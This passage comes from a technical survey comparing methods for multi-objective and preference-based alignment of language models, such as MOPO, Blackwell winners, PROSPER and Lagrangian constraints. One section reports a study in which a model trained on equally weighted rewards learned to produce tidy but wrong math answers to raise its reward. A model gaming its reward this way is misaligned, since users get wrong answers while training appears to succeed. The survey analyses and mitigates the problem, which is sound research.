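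Xiong and Singh report one number for each method and setting, without error bars. If the test scores had the standard error of 0.1 estimated earlier for 100 samples, MOPO's lead of 0.088 over MOD at equal importance could be due to chance. The two-group results also suggest noise. At equal importance, MOPO's policy for two groups was at most 0.708 from the first group's target, while its policy for that group alone was 0.720 away. Adding a requirement should not improve the result. The difference is only 0.012, but that is four times MOPO's lead over MOD in the two-group setting.

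Xiong and Singh used the same reward models to train the specialists and to score the policies, so the scores may be inflated, as Bai and colleagues found in their own training. Xiong and Singh do not report scores from a second set of reward models, which would test for inflation, or human ratings, which would test whether a shorter distance to the target set makes the responses better.

The experiments also report only averages, which can hide individual responses that score badly. Reporting the share of responses below a fixed score would reveal these and would require no extra training. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* raises the concern that the right weights may depend on the prompt or change during a conversation, whereas MOPO uses one set of weights for every prompt.

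### The cost of changing the target

The experiments better support the claim that adjusting MOPO to a new target takes little computation. Three PPO runs produced the specialists for all 22 targets in the paper, and each new target then needed seven rounds of 100 samples, or 700 responses. Methods that train on a non-linear reward would need 22 PPO runs for the same experiments. MOD and rewarded soups also reuse the specialists, so they share MOPO's advantage. Searching over seven sets of weights with either method would take about as much computation as MOPO's seven rounds.

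Easy adjustment is useful because developers may not know which target they want. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a parallel project that prepares a small portfolio of policies. For a wide range of combined scores, at least one policy in the portfolio should be close to the best available, so people can compare actual policies before choosing α and $p$.

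## Target sets for inconsistent preferences, from 2020 to 2026

MOPO and the methods before it assume that every response has a score on every objective and that people tend to prefer the response with the higher score. Scores rank responses from best to worst, but a group's preferences are sometimes circular, as when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some researchers therefore define target sets for win rates instead of scores.

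### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank the full answer, the careful answer and the refusal from the earlier example. The first wants information and ranks them full, careful, refusal. The second is cautious and ranks them careful, refusal, full. The third dislikes half-answers and ranks them refusal, full, careful. By two votes to one, the annotators prefer the full answer to the careful one, the careful answer to the refusal, and the refusal to the full answer.

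No reward function fits these votes. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a similar cycle to explain why. Each response would need a higher score than the next, and therefore a higher score than itself. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, when the true figure is 67%. Small errors in the fit then decide which response scores highest. A policy trained on those scores without a KL penalty gives that response every time, although two of the three annotators prefer a different one.

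*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three annotators draw their rankings independently from a standard random model. However, the cycle can be anywhere among the responses, and a cycle among bad responses does little harm if most people prefer some other response to all of them. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in human preference data.

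Cycles can also come from combining objectives. Suppose three responses have these scores for accuracy, clarity and brevity: A has (3, 1, 2), B has (2, 3, 1) and C has (1, 2, 3). A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A judge who picks whichever response wins on more objectives therefore has cyclic preferences, even though the ranking on each objective is consistent. A weighted sum of win rates can produce a cycle, as it does here with equal weights, but a weighted sum of scores can't.

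### The von Neumann winner

If every response loses to some other response, no single response is best. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed choosing at random instead. Its von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against every possible rival, counting a tie as half a win. For the three annotators, it gives each response a third of the time. Against the full answer, it ties when it also gives the full answer, wins 33% of comparisons when it gives the careful answer, and wins 67% when it gives the refusal, for an average of 50%.

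A von Neumann winner always exists. If the rival is known in advance, a policy can win half the time by copying it. With one criterion, the minimax theorem guarantees that a single policy can do at least as well against every rival. If one response beats all the others, it is the only von Neumann winner.

Dudík and colleagues also point out that adding copies of a response does not affect the von Neumann winner. But adding copies can change which response has the highest average win rate against a random rival. Language models can phrase the same answer in thousands of ways, so a criterion that depends on the number of versions would be hard to defend.

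*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same idea to language models, as a game in which two policies compete to produce the response that people prefer. Swamy and colleagues showed that training needs only one policy, because the game is symmetric and so both players can use the same strategy. The developer samples several responses from this policy and rewards each for the share of the others it beats.

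Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the solution of this game uses more than one response exactly when no response beats all the others. They see this as an advantage because a policy with several responses can preserve minority preferences that a reward-trained policy tends to lose.

### Win rates on several criteria

The von Neumann winner relies on the assumption that a mixture's win rate is the average of its parts' win rates. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021, first released in 2020) doubt that this holds for overall preferences. In their example, one self-driving policy is comfortable, another is fast, and 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. Under the averaging assumption, an even mixture of the two would beat the comfortable policy 45% of the time. But people may prefer the mixture to both policies because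 it is acceptably comfortable and acceptably fast.

They therefore ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately, and apply the averaging assumption to each criterion. For $k$ criteria, comparing policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ gives a vector $P(\pi,\pi')$ of $k$ win rates. The target set $S$ contains the acceptable vectors, such as those with at least 0.4 on both comfort and speed. The Blackwell winner is the policy whose worst-case distance from the target set is smallest:

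$$\pi^* \in \arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\mathrm{dist}\big(P(\pi,\pi'),\,S\big)$$

With a single criterion and a target of at least one half, this is the von Neumann winner.

Win rates don't need a fixed zero point, because comparisons determine them directly. But they are only relative, so a policy that wins 60% of harmlessness comparisons may still be dangerous if the policies it is compared with are worse.

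With several criteria, a policy may be unable to reach a win rate of one half on each. For example, suppose one response always wins on helpfulness and another always wins on harmlessness. A policy that gives the first response with probability $q$ wins $q/2$ of the helpfulness comparisons against the first response and $(1-q)/2$ of the harmlessness comparisons against the second. For both rates to reach one half, $q$ would have to be both 1 and 0, which is impossible. The best compromise is $q = 1/2$, which leaves a shortfall of 0.25 against each response.

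In a repeated game the same target is approachable, because copying a known rival gives (0.5, 0.5). But a developer usually has to choose a policy before knowing its rivals, and can't offset a bad round with a good one. Bhatia and colleagues therefore use the target set from Blackwell's theorem without the repeated play.

The worst-case distance can also reject sensible compromises. Suppose everyone agrees that the full answer is more helpful than the careful one, which is more helpful than the refusal, and that the order reverses for harmlessness. Always giving the careful answer wins no helpfulness comparisons against the full answer, so it falls 0.5 short. An even mixture of full answers and refusals falls only 0.25 short against either of those responses and reaches one half on both criteria against the careful answer. The Blackwell winner is therefore that mixture, which never includes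 the careful answer. Win rates measure how often a response is better but not by how much, so a response that is second best on every criterion can score poorly.

Bhatia and colleagues prove that their framework includes weighted sums of win rates as a special case, since the target "weighted win rate of at least one half" gives the same winner. The two-response example shows that weighted sums do not cover the whole framework. A weight above one half on helpfulness selects the first response, a lower weight selects the second, and at exactly one half every mixture ties.

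### Learning the Blackwell winner from comparisons

If the target set is convex, the worst-case distance is a convex function of the policy's probabilities, so a computer can minimise it reliably. One of Bhatia and colleagues' algorithms uses projections for this. In each round it does the following:

1. Find the rival against which the current policy is furthest from the target set.
2. Project the vector of win rates against that rival onto the target set.
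3. Use the projection direction as weights on the criteria, and move probability toward the responses that do best against that rival under those weights.

The output is the average of the policies from all rounds. With Euclidean distance, $d$ possible responses and $k$ criteria, its worst-case distance exceeds the minimum by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{2\ln d/T}$ after $T$ rounds. For five responses and five criteria, this bound is about 0.04 after 10,000 rounds.

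The developer has to estimate the win rates used in this calculation. Bhatia and colleagues analyse the obvious method of estimating every win rate from random comparisons and treating the estimates as exact. If distance is measured by the largest shortfall, the chosen policy's worst-case distance is within ε of the minimum after roughly $d^2k/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove that for many target sets no method can do much better. If every estimated win rate is within 0.07 of the truth, the chosen policy's worst-case distance is at most 0.14 above the minimum, even if the policy is quite different from the true winner.

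The factor $d^2$ makes this impractical for language models. Comparing only 1,000 candidate responses to one prompt on two criteria requires estimating almost a million win rates.

### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the Blackwell winner on simulated self-driving cars. They programmed five policies, A to E, and recorded each one on an empty road, among cones and among other cars. In the first phase, 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared every pair of policies. They said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and which they would choose to ride in.

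Policy C, which avoids collisions and drives conservatively, won the overall comparisons. It also won under all nine weightings of the criteria that Bhatia and colleagues tried, including one based on the importance that participants themselves gave to each criterion. The Blackwell winners were different. The researchers fixed two target sets before collecting any data:

| Target set | Requirements on win rates | Blackwell winner |
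| --- | --- | --- |
| First | at least 0.4 on collision risk, 0.2 on quickness and 0.3 on the others | R1: 31% E, 30% C, 15% B, 15% D, 9% A |
| Second | at least 0.25 on each, and at least 0.9 for aggressiveness and collision risk combined | R2: 65% E, 31% C, 4% the others |

In the second phase, 41 people compared R1 and R2 with the original policies. They preferred R2 to C (66%) but preferred C to R1 (71%). The one-sided p-value for R2 is 0.03. The hypothesis was that at least one suitable target set exists, and the study tried two, so a standard correction would double the p-value to 0.06. The study therefore gives some evidence that a well-chosen target set can beat both a weighted sum and a single overall comparison, and it shows that a badly chosen one can do worse than either.

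The published win rates also cast doubt on the averaging assumption. Given the first-phase results, the assumption implies that 44% of people would judge R1 less aggressive than C, and 45% would judge R2 less aggressive than C. The actual figures were 22% and 66%. Sampling error in groups of about 50 probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

One likely reason for the gap is that the car switched policies during a run. It drew a new policy every 18 steps, and most runs lasted 80 steps, so a single run could combine four or five driving styles. Miryoosefi and colleagues warned about such switching in their rover example. A language model that picks one complete response at random doesn't have this problem. The two phases also had different participants, which could explain part of the gap.

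### A winner that doesn't depend on the required level

In February 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University adapted the Blackwell winner to language models in *Back to Blackwell*. Their judge compares two responses on a list of criteria that may vary by prompt. The target set requires a win rate of at least $p$ on every criterion, and they measure distance from it by the maximum norm, which counts only the largest shortfall.

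If $p$ is at least one half, the worst-case distance is

$$\max_{\pi'}\Big(p-\min_k P_k(\pi,\pi')\Big)$$

If every win rate were above $p$, the true distance would be zero but the formula would give a negative number. This can't happen in the worst case, because a rival can always copy the policy and hold every win rate to one half. Changing $p$ shifts every policy's worst-case shortfall by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In the two-response example, the smallest worst-case shortfall is 0.25 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.45 for $p = 0.7$, and the even mixture is best in both cases.

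This differs from MOPO, where an unreachable target level can change the result a lot. The developer doesn't have to tune the level, but also loses a choice. The remaining problem is a max-min over criteria and rivals. A developer who wants 60% on harmlessness and only 50% on helpfulness has to keep the levels, because unequal levels shift the shortfalls by different amounts. Levels below one half can also matter. With $p = 0.2$, any mixture between 40% and 60% meets the target in the two-response example.

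A rival that may be any policy at all is too hard to train against, and it may make every policy look bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore charge the rival a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The value of a policy is

$$V(\pi)=\min_{w}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[w(x)\cdot P(\pi,\pi'\mid x)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

where $w(x)$ is a set of non-negative weights on the criteria for prompt $x$ that add up to 1. They call the policy with the highest value a Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner. In ordinary RLHF the penalty falls on the trained policy. Here it falls on the rival, and β controls how strong the rival can become.

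Self-play can't solve this problem, because the minimax theorem fails for several criteria, as the two-response example shows.

### PROSPER in three steps

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, PROSPER (Preference-based Optimization with a Single Player over Entire Rubrics), finds the winner by training only one policy, although the problem appears to require training a policy, a rival and a set of weights together.

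First, they remove the rival. For fixed weights and a fixed policy, the KL penalty gives the best rival an exact formula, much like the one behind DPO:

$$\pi'(y'\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(-w(x)\cdot P(\pi,y'\mid x)/\beta\big)$$

The rival puts more weight on responses that the trained policy beats less often. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time, and the trained policy beats the first 80% of the time and the second 30%. The rival then gives the second response 99% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 62% of the time with β = 1. The developer doesn't need to train the rival, because reweighting samples from the reference policy is enough.

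Next, they remove the weights. Substituting the rival's formula makes the value a concave function of the weights, so it reaches its minimum at a corner, where one criterion has all the weight. For each prompt, the developer therefore computes the policy's value on each criterion and keeps the lowest.

MOPO's projection direction usually spreads the weight over every objective that falls short, while PROSPER puts all the weight on the worst criterion. PROSPER can use a different criterion for each prompt, but MOPO uses the same weights for all prompts.

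Last, they turn the policy update into a regression. Let $g(z)$ be response $z$'s win rate on the worst criterion against the reweighted reference responses. The ideal update multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta\,g(z))$, where η is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Nobody can do that for every possible response, so PROSPER takes pairs of responses $z$ and $z'$ and minimises the average of

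$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big(\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(z)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(z')}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(z')}\Big)-\big(g(z)-g(z')\big)\right)^2$$

Taking the difference between two responses cancels the unknown rescaling factor. For example, if two responses are equally likely, their $g$ values differ by 0.4, and η = 1, the update's target is a split of about 60 to 40.

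### The guarantee and its limits

Zhang and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds at least one of the trained policies, $\hat\pi$, satisfies

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}}+\sqrt{C\,\epsilon}\right)$$

Here ε is the largest average squared error of the regression, and $C$ is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the best policy $\pi^*$ and under the reference policy. The first term falls at Blackwell's rate. The guarantee covers a single trained policy, so the developer doesn't have to deploy a mixture of policies from different rounds, as ApproPO requires. However, the theorem doesn't identify which round's policy to use.

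The second term can be very large for a language model. If the best policy makes every token of a 20-token response twice as likely as the reference policy does, $C$ is at least a million. The regression error would then have to be below $10^{-8}$ to bring $\sqrt{C\epsilon}$ down to 0.1.

A smaller mismatch is that the proof assumes the starting policy gives every response the same probability, while PROSPER starts from the reference policy. The same argument seems to work from the reference policy, with the logarithm of $C$ replacing the logarithm of the number of possible responses.

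In practice, Zhang and colleagues ran only two rounds, estimating each win rate from two samples of the current policy and two of the reference policy. With so few samples, a criterion may look worst only by chance. The theorem gives a reason for the update, but experiments are needed to show that it improves real models.

### Experiments on Qwen2.5

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The prompts came from WildChecklists, a dataset of real user requests for which a larger model had written checklists of criteria, such as whether an explanation contains enough factual detail. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, compared pairs of responses on each checklist item using a five-point scale. It judged each pair ten times, five times in each order, to offset any bias toward the response shown first.

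The main baseline was reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), which scores each response on every checklist item and combines the scores with weights that a language model chooses. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. In the single-score version, the judge sees the whole checklist and gives one overall preference. In the fixed-rival version, the rival is always the reference policy.

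Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the main benchmarks, use a model to judge responses to general requests, while IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Model | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.32 | 71.16 |
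| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.24 | 67.83 |
| Single score | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.21 | 69.87 |
| Fixed rival | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.64 | 73.75 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.61 | 69.50 |

PROSPER has the best score on three of the four Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measures. But its gain on Arena-Hard falls from 6.8 points to 1.9 after controlling for style, so the look of the responses may account for much of the improvement. Its IFEval score also drops by 1.66 points, and its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, drops from 68.42 to 65.97.

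The benefit of separate criteria depends on the test. On AlpacaEval, the 7-billion-parameter PROSPER model is only 0.1 points ahead of the single-score version, and it is slightly behind when the scores are controlled for length. On Arena-Hard it leads by 5 points. The evidence for separate criteria is stronger with the smaller model, where PROSPER scores 20.94 on length-controlled AlpacaEval and the single-score version scores 7.4.

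The fixed-rival results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Cycles can't affect this version, because it compares every response with the same reference policy and so gives each response an ordinary score on each criterion. It still achieves 5.2 of PROSPER's 6.8-point gain on Arena-Hard for the larger model, and 4.5 of the 5.4-point gain for the smaller one. Most of the improvement on that benchmark therefore doesn't require solving cyclic preferences. For the larger model, the adaptive rival helps more on AlpacaEval, where it adds 4.2 points.

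Zhang and colleagues retrained RLCF with their own optimiser to make the comparison with PROSPER fair, and they describe its results as comparable to those of the model that RLCF's developers released. That is true for Arena-Hard, but on length-controlled AlpacaEval the released model scores 28.08 and the retrained one 17.24. PROSPER's lead on this measure is therefore 20 points over the retrained model but less than 10 over the released one.

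### What model judges add and hide

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B has cyclic preferences by having it compare responses to 100 held-out prompts. Cycles were common once there were enough responses to compare. Judging each checklist item separately made cycles less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

Some of these cycles may be noise. If three responses are equally good and a judge picks the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Chance cycles become more likely with more responses. A reward model can represent equally good responses by giving them the same score. Repeating the comparisons and counting only the cycles that reappear would show how often the judge's preferences are really inconsistent.

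The judge used in training, Qwen3-14B, also supplied some of the evidence for PROSPER. On 500 held-out prompts, it preferred PROSPER's responses to the original model's about three quarters of the time and to RLCF's about two thirds of the time. This shows that training worked as intended, but a policy trained on one judge's preferences should do well with that judge. The benchmark scores are better evidence because a different model, gpt5-mini, judged the responses. But both judges may favor certain styles, and Zhang and colleagues used Arena-Hard results to choose how many response pairs to keep for training. They list a single random seed and report no error bars, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

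No people rated the trained models' responses. Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-14B as the judge because it agreed relatively well with their own judgements, which is a reasonable way to choose a judge but a limited test of its accuracy. Judging also used by far the most compute, at about 800 GPU-hours for each model and round, compared with 32 for generating responses and 24 for training.

The checklists matter as much as the judge. PROSPER trains on whichever item the policy does worst on, regardless of its importance. If a user wants an accurate and funny explanation, and the model is weakest at jokes, all the weight for that prompt goes to humour. RLCF's importance weights are meant to prevent this. If a checklist omits a safety concern, nothing in PROSPER's training objective addresses it, and the experiments don't report a separate harmlessness score. A developer who needs a guaranteed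 level of harmlessness would have to add harmlessness to every checklist and measure it on an absolute scale.

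## Constraints and adaptive weights in 2025 and 2026

A developer who needs a guaranteed level of harmlessness can also impose it as a constraint and maximise helpfulness among the policies that satisfy it. The usual way to solve this problem also adjusts the objectives' weights during training, using a rule closely related to projection.

### Multipliers as moving weights

Let $v_0(\pi)$ be a policy's average score on the main objective and $v_j(\pi)$ its score on an objective with required level $b_j$. The Lagrangian method gives each constraint a non-negative number $\lambda_j$, called a multiplier, and solves

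$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; v_0(\pi)+\sum_j \lambda_j\big(v_j(\pi)-b_j\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

For fixed multipliers, the policy maximises a weighted sum with weight 1 on the main objective and $\lambda_j$ on each constrained one. After each policy update, the multipliers change by

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\;\lambda_j+\eta\,(b_j-v_j)\big\}$$

where η is a step size. This is almost ApproPO's rule for changing its weights, except that ApproPO keeps the weight vector's length at or below 1, whereas multipliers can grow without limit.

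The link to the projection direction is a short calculation. Suppose the multipliers start at zero and the update never has to stop one at zero. After $T$ rounds with average scores $\bar v$,

$$\lambda_j=\eta T\,(b_j-\bar v_j),\qquad u_j=\frac{b_j-\bar v_j}{\lVert b-\bar v\rVert}$$

The second formula gives the projection direction for a target set defined by minimum levels when the average is below all of them. Both rules therefore weight the constrained objectives in proportion to their average shortfalls. The projection direction always has length 1, whereas the size of the multipliers determines how much weight the constraints get relative to the main objective.

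In the three-response example, suppose the developer maximises helpfulness subject to harmlessness of at least 5, without a KL penalty. The best policy mixes 40% full answers with 60% careful ones and scores (7.2, 5). The two answers tie at the optimal multiplier, 0.6. With a step size of 0.125 and exact best responses, the multiplier instead cycles through 0.375, 0.75, 0.5, 0.875 and 0.625. The policy gives only full answers in two of these rounds and only careful ones in the other three. The average score over each cycle is (7.2, 5), but no single round's policy achieves it.

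### Levels already met and levels out of reach

If the average meets every required level, the projection rule gives no direction for further updates and training can stop. A constrained method continues to improve the main objective, whose weight stays at 1 while the multipliers fall toward zero. For a target of at least 7 on the first objective and at least 5 on the second, training with the projection rule can stop at (7, 5.33), while the constrained method continues to (7.2, 5).

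Neither rule improves a constrained objective beyond its required level. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* when they trained Mistral-7B with Safe RLHF, which constrains average harmlessness to be at least zero. Average harmlessness rose only from 1.78 to 1.83, while helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02. They suspect the multiplier fell quickly because the starting model was already close to meeting the constraint. Safe RLHF did roughly what the constraint required, though they count the result against it. The required level was too low for the purpose, since only 68% of the final responses were harmless.

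The two rules differ more when the required levels are unreachable. Suppose the developer wants the funniest assistant with helpfulness of at least 8 and harmlessness of at least 6, which no policy can reach. The average shortfalls can't both vanish, so the multipliers keep growing. If the shortfalls stay at the Euclidean compromise of 1.03 and 0.62 and the step size is 0.1, the multipliers add up to about 16.5 after 100 rounds and 165 after 1,000. Humour's share of the total weight is about 6% after 100 rounds and 0.6% after 1,000. As that share shrinks, the method behaves more like the projection rule, and its average scores approach the same compromise of 6.97 for helpfulness and 5.38 for harmlessness.

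The KL penalty also has less effect over time because the Lagrangian, unlike MOPO, doesn't rescale the weights to add up to 1. After 100 rounds, a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of about 0.006 with rescaled weights. A developer who sets impossible levels may therefore get a policy far from the reference policy, where the reward models are least reliable. A cap on the multipliers would limit this, but it would also weaken enforcement when the levels are difficult yet reachable.

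### A guarantee for the last policy

The cycling in the example is a general problem because developers usually deploy the last policy rather than the average. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which one player raises $xy$ by changing $x$ and the other lowers it by changing $y$. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step, or 64% over 100 steps.

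The optimistic primal-dual method starts each round by predicting the next policy and multipliers from the previous round's information. It then updates the current policy using the predicted multipliers, and the current multipliers using the predicted policy's scores. In the experiments, the multiplier update replaces the latest gradient $g_t$ with $2g_t-g_{t-1}$. If the shortfall was 0.5 last round and is 0.3 now, the update uses 0.1, so the multiplier grows more slowly before the policy reaches the required level, which reduces overshoot.

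For exact updates over all possible policies, they prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)+\lVert\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t\rVert^2\;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1},\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

where $\hat\pi_t$ is the latest policy, $\pi^*$ is the best one and $C$ is a constant. This is a stronger kind of guarantee than MOPO's, which covers a mixture of all rounds' policies. The best policy may still randomise between responses, but one network does the randomising.

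The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every required level by a margin, so it doesn't cover requirements that no policy can meet. For a neural network, an error term remains no matter how long training lasts. This term contains the factor $2/(1-\rho)$, so if ρ is 0.99, it is 200 times the basic error of an update. The basic error depends partly on the smallest probability that a policy gives any response, which is tiny for long texts. The theorem explains why prediction should help, but it doesn't give developers a usable bound on how far the final model falls short of the required levels.

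Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with the Safe RLHF reward and cost models, and deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint while the ordinary one became less safe, which supports the claim about stability. The experiment doesn't show that prediction helps when the step sizes are well tuned. The implementation also used standard PPO for the policy and applied the prediction only to the multiplier.

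Changing a level normally requires retraining. Li and colleagues also describe one-shot methods, which use the formula for the best policy to find the multipliers before training, and then train once.

### The other method called MOPO

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) constrains win rates instead of rewards. The method maximises the win rate on a primary objective against a comparison policy, minus a KL penalty of strength τ, while keeping the win rates on the other objectives above thresholds. It therefore needs neither reward models nor a fixed zero on the reward scale.

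Let $p(y)$ be response $y$'s average win rate on the primary objective and $q_j(y)$ its win rate on objective $j$. For given multipliers, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{p(y)+\sum_j\lambda_j q_j(y)}{\tau}\Big)$$

Suppose one response has win rates of 0.6 and 0.8, another has 0.7 and 0.3, and the multiplier on the second win rate is 0.5. The weighted totals are 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0 and 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first response over the second by about 4.5. The method constrains a deliberately low estimate of each secondary win rate, so that a lucky sample doesn't make a bad policy look acceptable.

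In practice, the algorithm regularly resets each threshold to a fraction of the win rate that an earlier policy achieved. With a fraction of 0.9, if that policy won 60% of harmlessness comparisons, the threshold is 54%. If every later policy only just met its threshold, the threshold would be about 35% after five updates. The constraint therefore limits how fast performance on an objective can decline, but doesn't keep it above a level the developer chose. The algorithm also updates the reference policy at the same intervals, so the KL penalty doesn't keep the final model close to the original one either.

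Agnihotri and colleagues fine-tuned phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On a normalised scale, it scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. Rewards-in-context, the strongest baseline, scored 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20, slightly better only on harmlessness. Agnihotri and colleagues claim that their method provably achieves Pareto optimality, but this depends on suitable thresholds, and they leave a rigorous analysis to future work.

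### When fixed weights get stuck

Other recent methods have no required levels and adapt the weights as training proceeds. For comparison, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the weights fixed in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*. They scored responses for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and added the four scores with equal weights. They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each response according to how many standard deviations it scores above the group's mean.

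On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, their smallest model's safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70 and its meaningfulness score from 0.61 to 0.65. The reward model used for training also produced these scores. If the trained model had failed a final check on sensitive prompts, they would have raised the weight on safety and continued training. Adaptive methods try to replace this manual adjustment.

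Giving every reward equal weight can make a model less accurate even as its total reward rises. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn 2 points, while a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 1.

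No reward model was faulty here, and a correct, tidy answer would have earned 3 points. The best policy for the weighted sum was fine, but training got stuck before reaching it. If every response in a GRPO group is tidy and wrong, they all score the same, so the group provides no training signal for accuracy. This problem is separate from the question of which policies a weighted sum can select.

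Yuan and colleagues' remedy is Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP). "Projection" here means turning several scores into one number, not finding the nearest point of a target set. AMRP keeps a running mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each reward, along with the latest change $\Delta_i$ in the mean. With the default settings, the weights are

$$w_i\;\propto\;\ln\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big)\,\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\big)$$

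where $\bar\mu$ is the mean over all rewards. The three factors favour rewards that lag, vary a lot or have stopped improving. If 10% of answers are correct, 95% pass on format, 95% pass on length and nothing is changing, accuracy gets about 96% of the total weight.

These are the average results on three mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
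| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Higher for rewards that recently improved | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP is the only trained version more accurate than the original model. But its mean score over the three objectives is lower than with equal weights, so it is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two. AMRP doesn't take that priority into account. It favoured accuracy because accuracy lagged, and this happened to match what the researchers wanted.

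The collapse also depended on the training algorithm. With PPO instead of GRPO, accuracy was 54.3 with equal fixed weights and 57.8 with AMRP, a gap of 3.5 points instead of 23. When the three rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, AMRP's overall gain over fixed weights was about half a point. The evidence that fixed weights encourage reward hacking is good for GRPO with one difficult reward and two easy ones, but much weaker elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues leave safety alignment to future work.

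Safety requirements would test AMRP because it compares each reward with the average of the rewards, not with a required level. If harmlessness averages 0.95 and helpfulness 0.6, the first factor gives helpfulness 3.5 times as much weight as harmlessness, even if the product requires harmlessness of 0.99. A projection rule with a target of 0.99 would keep some weight on harmlessness until the policy reached that target.

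### Balancing gradients

Gradient-balancing methods look at how each objective would change the model's parameters. Let $g_i$ be the gradient that improves objective $i$. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses non-negative weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1 and minimise

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i\,g_i\Big\rVert$$

This is also a projection, since it finds the point nearest to zero among all weighted averages of the gradients. But it is in the space of parameter changes, where no point represents an acceptable model. A small step along the result improves every objective unless the result is zero, in which case no small step can improve them all and the model is Pareto stationary.

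MGDA improves all the objectives that receive weight at the same rate, even if one hardly needs improving. Li and colleagues' gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO) divides each gradient by its length before choosing the weights. If two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 4 and 1, MGDA improves both objectives equally, while GAPO improves the first four times as fast. Li and colleagues assume that an objective with a larger gradient has more room to improve.

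These are their results on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and safety comparisons:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
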